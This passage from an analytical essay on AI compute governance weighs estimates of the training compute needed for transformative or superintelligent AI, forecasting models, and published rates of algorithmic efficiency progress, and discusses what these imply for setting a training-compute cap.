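Barnett suggested a more intuitive way to choose the slowdown factor, which is to estimate how much text Chinchilla could write before its reasoning became incoherent. Someone who thinks it could write a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. With that range, the formula gives about 5 × 10^30 to 2 × 10^35 FLOP for a model that has to write one convincing paper.

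That is close to Barnett's 2023 estimate that transformative AI would require between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound. Later that year he described his view as a distribution centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a two-thirds chance that the requirement is between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP, and a 95% chance that it is between 10^26 and 10^38.

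One critic thought this was still too high, since developers would probably find something more efficient than imitating people. He considered about 10^29 FLOP a reasonable guess, because that is four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, twice the gap in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Barnett replied that the gap between those models was nearer three orders of magnitude once better algorithms were included, so 10^32 FLOP, a thousand times the critic's guess, was only a little over two such jumps away.

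### How well the method holds up

In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the method elegant and thought it a useful input to other forecasts, but he doubted several of its assumptions. He suspected that people sometimes misread the evidence as well as learning slowly from it, because a judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it by updating faster. A model might also write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake, like the misshapen hands in AI-generated pictures. The average evidence per token would then poorly predict how long a judge needs to identify the model.

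He was less sure about another assumption, that language has stable statistics, so a long enough sample represents the whole. Texts that report new discoveries may violate this assumption, and a transformative model is supposed to produce such discoveries.

Sempere also pointed out that the law has several adjustable constants and might fit past data better than future data. The five constants were fitted to data from over 400 models, so I am less worried about the fit than about how far the method extrapolates it.

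The calculation for 0.01 nats extrapolates to nine orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used. By the same formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a model with about 4 × 10^14 parameters on about 3 × 10^17 tokens of text, nearly 18,000 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3.

The constants are also uncertain. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the Chinchilla fit from the data points in DeepMind's published graph. They found that the published constants fit those points poorly, and that the Chinchilla paper's margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the constants from their fit, the compute needed to reach an excess loss of 0.01 nats falls from 6 × 10^32 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

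Experiments could remove some of the uncertainty, an advantage over the biological estimates. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person or a model wrote it. If this measured the slowdown to within a factor of two, the slowdown's contribution to the uncertainty would shrink from more than nine orders of magnitude to about two. They also suggested applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute that programs needed is already known. The required length of text is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what length is enough to transform an economy until a model has transformed one.

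### Why the method stops at human level

The Direct Approach measures how closely a model imitates the people who wrote its training data. As the excess error approaches zero, the imitation becomes perfect, and no length of text or slowdown factor corresponds to surpassing those people. A very good predictor might pick up abilities that the writers lacked. For example, a model could better predict the results section of a paper if it could work out how the experiment turns out without running it. But the Chinchilla law does not predict when such abilities would appear or how strong they would be.

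Another limitation is that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, while setting a cap requires a lower bound. The compute needed for human-level work probably does not exceed its estimates, so they can show that a cap is too loose. But a cap far below them could still be above the true requirement if some method needs less compute than imitation.

The other gap MIRI identified is that the scaling law assumes fixed algorithms and data quality. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that its constants apply only to the model type and dataset DeepMind used. The formula counts tokens regardless of content, so a page of spam counts as much as a page of physics. Epoch AI accounted for better algorithms with a separate forecast. It started from an estimate that image-recognition algorithms had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, then adjusted this using one poll on how well the rate would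 carry over to transformative AI and another on how long it could last. Any FLOP figure from the Direct Approach therefore applies only to the algorithms of a particular year.

### Forecasting models that assume a requirement

Most forecasting models predict the date of a milestone by projecting when effective compute will reach an assumed requirement. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model works this way and adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar calculation inside a model of the whole economy.

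The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, described its model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. Thomas Kwa presented a simplified version, with 8 parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

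| Model | Milestone | Assumed requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | AI that can do all tasks | Median of 10^36 FLOP | Biological estimates |
| GATE | AI that can do all tasks | 3 × 10^36 effective FLOP, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's distribution |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | No absolute figure | Trends in the abilities and use of current AI |
| Kwa's simplified model | AI that can do 99% of AI research | About 10^3 to 2 × 10^10 times the effective compute of January 2026 | Judgements about how much AI research current systems can do |

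Davidson's model and GATE don't provide independent evidence about the requirement, since both took their figures for it from the biological literature. GATE's figure may also be out of date. GATE measures effective compute relative to the software of early 2025, but Cotra's estimates were for the algorithms of 2020, and the explanation of GATE's figure mentions no adjustment for the five years between. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the adjustment would be about 240-fold, the same as for Cotra's own figures.

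GATE also limits how far software progress can go, which matters for a cap because it determines how low the requirement could eventually fall. The default limit is a 100,000-fold improvement on 2025, within a range from 50-fold to 100-million-fold. GATE's developers call the default highly speculative. One of their arguments for it is that the raw human lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is only a trillionth of Davidson's median. With the default values, software progress could eventually lower the requirement to about 3 × 10^31 actual FLOP. With the lowest requirement and the highest software limit in GATE's ranges, it would fall to 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

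The AI Futures Project looked for better evidence than comparisons with the brain and used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. It estimated how task length grows with effective compute, chose a length that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and calculated the effective compute needed to reach that length. It is unclear what task length is long enough, or whether any finite length is. The trend could also speed up as AI improves, and METR found that changing the parameter for this speedup could move the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

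Kwa did not use task length. He assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that effective compute would have to grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold for that share to rise from 50% to 73%. Extending his formula to 99% gives the range in the table, from about 1,000 to 24 billion times the level of January 2026. The requirement spans seven orders of magnitude, even though his median date for reaching it, 2032, looks fairly precise.

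In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that uplift was then about 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On those estimates, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

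Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic employees reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He took into account that they were likely overestimating it. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give almost four years.

### Whether the forecasts narrow the range

Forecasters can reasonably argue that these models are more than guesswork. Newer versions start from existing systems, so they don't have to treat both a child's lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution as plausible benchmarks. The three methods in the AI Futures Model gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo said made him somewhat more confident. Kwa's model has about a quarter as many parameters and gave broadly similar results. After trying several variations, Kwa thought any reasonable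 model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

Because effective compute grows so fast, large errors in the compute requirement also produce fairly small errors in the forecast date. When one forecaster raised the requirement in Davidson's model 100,000-fold, from 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, the forecast moved from 2029 to 2044. With a faster rate of software progress, which was closer to the data, it moved only six years, from 2027 to 2033.

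Reversing the argument converts a forecast date into a compute requirement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, as it did from 2020 to 2025, it will by then be about 100 times its mid-2026 level. For a government preparing for automated AI research, this estimate is much more useful than a range from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP.

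However, the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. They tried to do so without first looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Kwa built his model from theirs. He named two main uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks. These are close to the two gaps that MIRI's team sees in scaling laws.

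The forecasts are also hard to use for setting a compute cap, because they concern effective compute and a cap limits actual FLOP. Suppose the Automated Coder needs 100 times the effective compute of mid-2026. Developers could reach that with training runs 100 times larger, with runs ten times larger and algorithms ten times better, or with runs the same size and algorithms 100 times better. A forecaster can get the date right without knowing which of these will happen, but a regulator needs to know in order to set the cap. If a cap held training runs at their 2026 size and software kept improving threefold a year, the Automated Coder would arrive in a little over four years. At the fivefold rate that Kwa assumes, it would take just under three.

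Effective compute may itself be a poor measure. It treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier, and GATE's developers warn that this ignores how an improvement can help more at one scale than at another. The AI Futures Project now displays a benchmark index by default instead of effective compute, partly because it finds the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

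Superintelligence comes later in the AI Futures Model, and its forecasters define it more precisely than most. In almost every kind of cognitive work, the AI has to surpass the best humans by twice as much as those humans surpass a typical professional. The forecasters are less confident in this part of the model. In some simulations, progress stalls after AI takes over AI research and resumes only with more compute. In the fastest ones, AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence follows within months without any increase in compute. With forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters, the 2025 version gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. The 2026 update made very fast transitions less likely by including the time needed to train new models with better algorithms.

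## What released models show about falling compute needs

The main evidence on how fast software improves comes from models that developers have released. If this year's model gets the same test scores as last year's with a tenth of the training compute, the compute requirement for those scores appears to have fallen tenfold. The real fall is smaller if last year's developer used more compute than it needed to, a problem that affects most of the estimates below. Researchers usually call these savings algorithmic progress, but they come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

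Nearly everyone who has measured the fall in compute needs thinks it is fast, but they disagree about whether it is closer to threefold or sixtyfold a year. Within a few years, that gap greatly changes where a compute cap would have to be set.

### Fitting a line

The simpler of the two common methods starts with a capability level, such as a particular average score on a set of tests. A researcher finds the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The points should lie roughly on a straight line, whose slope is the rate at which the compute requirement falls.

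Aaron Scher of MIRI's governance team used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In one of his examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and was more capable, but took about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given level of capability would fall about 40-fold in a year.

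Scher fitted trend lines for the training compute needed to reach each of twelve capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten tests. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most showed a fall of about 60-fold a year. After also considering other evidence, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

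### Fitting a formula

The second method uses all the models at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers took the Chinchilla law and let each parameter and each token become more useful over time:

L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

As before, L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. The new symbols are t, the number of years since a reference date, and g and h, the rates at which better software reduces the parameters and data needed for a given error. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for that error falls at the combined rate g + h.

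Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year, which is usually rounded to three. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. But Ho and colleagues' data cover only pretraining and stop in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

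Prediction error on old collections of text is also a poor way to compare recent models, and most tests become too easy within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the researchers got around this by combining 38 tests into a single scale that covers 179 models. They then related a model's score to its training compute, F:

score = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the software stays the same, and b measures the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained each generation with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The annual saving in compute is therefore:

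e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold figure depends heavily on k. With the value from Llama 2 alone, it is fourfold, and with the value from Llama 3.1, it is twentyfold. A low k means that extra compute helps little, so the formula assigns more of the observed improvement to software. The same researchers also fitted lines at ten overlapping capability levels. The resulting rates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers considered them less reliable than the formula's.

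Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Published estimates of how much pretraining compute needs fall each year ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their margins of error. Ho's best guess, which also counts post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho said this guess might change from day to day.

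### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is that each line is fitted to very few models. Scher's lines have between two and eight points, so a single unusual model can make a line far too steep. At one capability level, where the first model was Grok 3, the fitted line showed compute needs falling 30,000-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached that level about a week after Grok 3 with much less compute, and it is implausible that software improved that much in a week. Ho gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute needs would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

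Critics suspected that Scher's figures were high because of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models known for using a lot of compute. When Scher left both out, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer of the two headline numbers.

The choice of capability level matters just as much. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, which is about a 3-fold fall each year. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year.

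Undisclosed compute also distorts the lines. Scher had to leave out o1, for example. If o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

Researchers also have to decide whose models to count. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro. Their results imply three quite different annual rates:

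| What is measured | Total fall in compute | Approximate fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements shared by the whole field | 7.5-fold in about 20 months | 3.5-fold |
| Cheapest model from a major developer to reach a low fixed score | 50-fold in a little over two years | 6-fold |
| Cheapest model from any developer to reach that score | 8,000-fold in a little over two years | 60-fold |

These three rates span much of the range between the 2024 estimate and Scher's. A regulator should care most about the last one, because the compute requirement is by definition the least compute that would work, whoever uses it. But that rate is also the least trustworthy, because searching hundreds of models for the one that used the least compute tends to find models whose compute has been underestimated or whose developer trained them specifically for the test.

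Even a single company's models vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, after adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

Training for the test may inflate every estimate. Developers in 2025 could prepare their models for tests that did not exist in 2023, so the comparison understates how good older models were. Ho thinks correcting for this should lower the estimates only slightly, because improvements on tests carry over to other work to some extent.

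Some evidence suggests that the rate at which compute needs fall depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later models well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold annual saving on every task. They suggest that an average rate may combine large savings on some abilities with small savings on others, and nobody knows which kind of ability superintelligence would depend on.

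### Whitfill's objection

Formulas avoid the problem of steep lines through a few points, but the 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date, as Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. In reality, some are well ahead of others, and the quality of their software probably affects how much data and compute they choose to use.

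Suppose a developer with excellent software can lead the market with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs more data to compete. Large datasets will then tend to go with poor software, making data look less useful than it is. As a result, the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which is how it measures software progress, and its estimate of that progress is too high. If the best developers also use the most data, the estimate is too low.

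Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and release dates from the 2024 study, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 93% a year when the correlation between software quality and the amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much software quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

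Controlled experiments suggest that the 2024 study overstated how fast the compute requirement fell. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces a model's error. Experiments that hold the software fixed put it at about 0.37, but the study's fit gave about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the study's growth rate was about nine times too high, and the requirement fell only about 1.12-fold a year instead of threefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data, but in the 2026 review Anson Ho called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the 2024 paper.

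A rate as low as 1.12-fold is hard to believe given the results of individual models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, and the newer model does far better on a standard test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this pair alone implies that the compute needed for a given performance fell 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Whitfill's argument is a better reason to distrust the precision of the formulas than to conclude that software has barely improved.

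Like effective compute, most of these formulas assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that experiments have shown this to be wrong, and that past improvements have mostly saved a larger share in large training runs. If so, a rate measured on small models may not apply to the large runs that a cap is meant to stop.

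Better measurements of efficiency progress would help with forecasting AI progress as well as setting caps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. They did so in 49% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happened 85% of the time in the fastest fifth.

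Tadepalli's rate mainly describes the fall in compute needed to run a finished model, because that determines how many automated researchers a given number of chips can support. Data on running models are so thin that half the weight in the estimate comes from studies of training. The pooled figure is about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Ho's best guess for training compute, tenfold, is above that interval.

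### What three years would do

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls at a constant rate. A run of that size would take 30 days on about 96,000 H100s operating at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The table gives the requirement after three years at different published rates of decline.

| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Requirement after three years, in FLOP | H100s needed for a 30-day run |
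|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12-fold | The 2024 rate after Whitfill's ninefold correction | 7 × 10^25 | 70,000 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 4 × 10^24 | 3,600 |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10^23 | 100 |
| 20-fold | Scher's expectation, published by MIRI | 10^22 | 12 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average for 2023 to 2025 | 5 × 10^20 | 1, for about 13 days |

If the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, a developer would still need a cluster costing tens of millions of dollars or more. If it falls tenfold a year, a university department could afford the chips. At sixtyfold a year, one person with one chip could do the training in two weeks.

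The rate at which compute needs fall also determines how long a fixed cap lasts. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would drop below MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 in a little over four years if needs fell threefold a year, in two years at tenfold, and in less than 14 months at sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites rates from threefold to sixtyfold. It concludes that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

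The lower rows of the table extrapolate well beyond anything researchers have measured reliably. A sixtyfold saving each year compounds to 216,000-fold over three years. The 2024 study's much slower rate still implied a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but the study's authors could not find a saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. They noted that such examples would be rare anyway, because few early researchers trained models with huge amounts of compute.

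Ho has a similar doubt about the tenfold rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's software about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, and Ho suspects that much of the measured improvement comes from better data and from efficiency gains that grow with the size of the training run.

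### Catching up and getting there first

Each line starts with a model that has already reached the chosen level, so the slope measures how quickly other developers catch up with an existing capability. Nobody has reached superintelligence, and the first developer to do so may not get the same reduction in compute.

Developers catching up to a leader know that the goal is achievable, and they often know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. A developer trying to reach a new level has no stronger model to learn from, so rates that include distillation probably overstate how fast the compute requirement falls before anyone reaches that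 level.

However, Scher mentions that better software might save more compute at the frontier than it does for followers. If extra compute brings less and less improvement at the frontier, reaching the next level with old software might take a vast amount of it.

Researchers can't settle this by looking at released models, because to measure the saving at a new level they would need to know how much compute the old software would have taken to reach it. Someone would have had to train a version of GPT-4 with 2023 methods and perhaps a hundred times the compute, then keep increasing the compute until it matched a 2026 model. No developer has a reason to do that, since anyone who can afford such a run will use the best software available. Researchers usually extrapolate instead from small models trained with the old methods, as with k in the Llama comparison.

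Trends in the best available models don't show how much each cause contributed either. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Larger training runs, better software and longer reasoning before each answer could all have contributed to the faster trend.

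Until someone builds a superintelligence, a regulator has to keep the compute cap below a requirement that is falling at an unobserved rate. If someone does build one, perhaps in a country outside the agreement, the catch-up rate will help determine how soon other developers could build their own within the cap. Anyone with access to the first system's outputs could then use distillation.

### The frontier in 2026

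Some of the best evidence about the frontier comes from Anthropic. When it published its record of pretraining loss in December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. The largest ones may have used more.

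Even 10^26 FLOP is only a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, so at least one developer reached new levels of capability in 2026 with far less compute. That amount is also below Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, an older and weaker model. Either that estimate was too high or Anthropic later trained a better model with less compute.

This is closer to evidence about first reaching a new capability than anything in the fitted lines, but it does not provide a rate, because Anthropic gave an upper limit instead of a figure for each model and Grok 4 was probably an inefficient run. The remark does agree with a METR staff member's impression, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

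Anthropic's and OpenAI's published loss curves don't show how far compute needs have fallen. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but a fall in loss can come from more compute or from better software. Loss also doesn't reflect post-training. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that publicly downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best such models overall.

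The abilities of the 2026 models make it more urgent to know how much training compute superintelligence would need, but they don't establish the amount. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes how AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours in 2026. AI systems have also produced hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades. The best models are now better than nearly everyone at finding proofs.

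Current models are not superior at everything. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research mostly consists of the well-defined problems at which current systems excel. Strengths also differ between models. In a September 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

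Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Even that would fall short of superintelligence as most proposals define it. Some systems are now superhuman at proving theorems, but nobody has yet observed how much more compute it takes to surpass humans in nearly all cognitive work.

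## Experiments on better algorithms and better data

Researchers can train small models and change one thing at a time to separate the effects of algorithms, data and training compute, which can't be separated by comparing released models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for algorithms in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

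In these experiments, most of the saving came from improvements that help more in larger training runs. A low compute cap might therefore slow the fall in the compute requirement, which complicates the objection to a cap.

### Removing improvements one at a time

The first experiments used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

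Most of the modern components saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44. Newer schedules for the size of each learning step saved less than 5%. The two largest savings, each a little under twofold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range and from Adam, a method for deciding how to adjust the parameters.

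The savings also overlapped. Testing four components separately suggested a combined saving of 3.4-fold, but reverting all four together showed a saving of only 1.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping parts one by one therefore exaggerates how much each has improved.

At this small size, the tested improvements together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Improvements taken from other studies contributed less than another factor of 10. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

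### Two lines of different slope

Next they tested whether the savings grow with compute. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and compared them with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a leading design for language models before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token.

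At about 10^15 FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM for the same error. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times less. (A revision in November 2026 raised these figures to 7.9 and 29.)

On a graph of prediction error against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, each design gives a nearly straight line sloping downwards. An improvement that saves the same proportion of compute at every size moves the whole line to the left. The transformer's line is also steeper than the other design's, so its improvement is scale-dependent. The horizontal gap between the two lines, which shows the proportion of compute saved, widens as compute increases.

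Gundlach and colleagues fitted these lines to the error above 1.9 nats, their estimate of the irreducible error, with C as training compute:

LSTM: excess error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: excess error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

At equal error, the LSTM's compute is proportional to the transformer's compute, C, raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The saving therefore grows as C^0.39, so ten times as much compute makes it about 2.4 times as large. A 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16 FLOP would become roughly 9,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

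The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that developers should increase model size and data together. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, this correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

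Gundlach and colleagues then applied their results to companies' past training runs. In the version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, they account for a 6,930-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, with close to 90% of it from scale-dependent changes. That percentage is measured on a logarithmic scale because savings multiply. The scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 2,700 and everything else a factor of about 2.6. The November revision halved the total to 3,360-fold but left the scale-dependent share almost unchanged, at 88%.

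If they are right, a yearly rate of software progress can be misleading. Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers and then only made the transformers larger. Their software would have seemed to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, even though nobody had invented anything new after the switch. It would not have improved at all when compared with the first transformer.

Byrnes, who defended the human-lifetime estimate, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the threefold yearly rate found by Ho and colleagues comes mostly from this effect. One reader replied that Ho and colleagues' data included models of many sizes from each period, so a formula should be able to separate the effect of time from that of compute. But later models also tend to be larger, as the reader acknowledged, so the separation is poor.

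### How far the extrapolation holds

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The transformers used less than about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTMs less than 10^17, but the largest savings come from extrapolating the trend lines to 10^23 FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia chips of a type introduced in 2017.

The lines fit very closely within the range they tested, but the extrapolation is so long that a small inaccuracy in slope has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues kept the errors at 10^16 FLOP as measured and changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction. The total saving then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho raised the more basic doubt that the amount of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

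The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers but have rarely tried to scale up LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for an older optimizer that researchers had long considered much worse than Adam.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates scale dependence. DeepSeek-V3 uses a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. The paper counts this as a fixed twofold saving, but James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) cites two other studies that found larger savings. One estimated 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ considerably, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

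The revision's smaller total is easier to believe. Byrnes had thought it odd that the earlier version accounted for nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain even though it left out several important advances, such as methods for handling long texts. The revised figure leaves a factor of 6.5 for whatever the experiments missed.

### What a low cap would do to the requirement

A cap set below current training runs would stop developers from using known methods at larger scales, where they save more compute. It could also prevent developers from noticing new methods that have little advantage below the cap. Even promising ideas need to be tested in large runs. Alex Paino, who helped OpenAI train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements work in small runs but disappoint in large ones.

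Tillman used Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures to estimate the size of the first effect. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if the comparison follows the growth in training runs, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. That lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress would be much slower still without another invention of that importance. Tillman concludes that a hard limit on run size would be more effective than MIRI's threefold yearly rate implies, and that there is less need to restrict research on algorithms as well.

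A commenter on the LessWrong post *revisiting algorithmic progress* takes the opposite view, arguing that researchers find better algorithms through many small experiments, so stopping only very large runs would barely slow them. This is a good argument about improvements that save the same proportion of compute at every size, but in Gundlach and colleagues' results those improvements account for only about a tenth of the gain.

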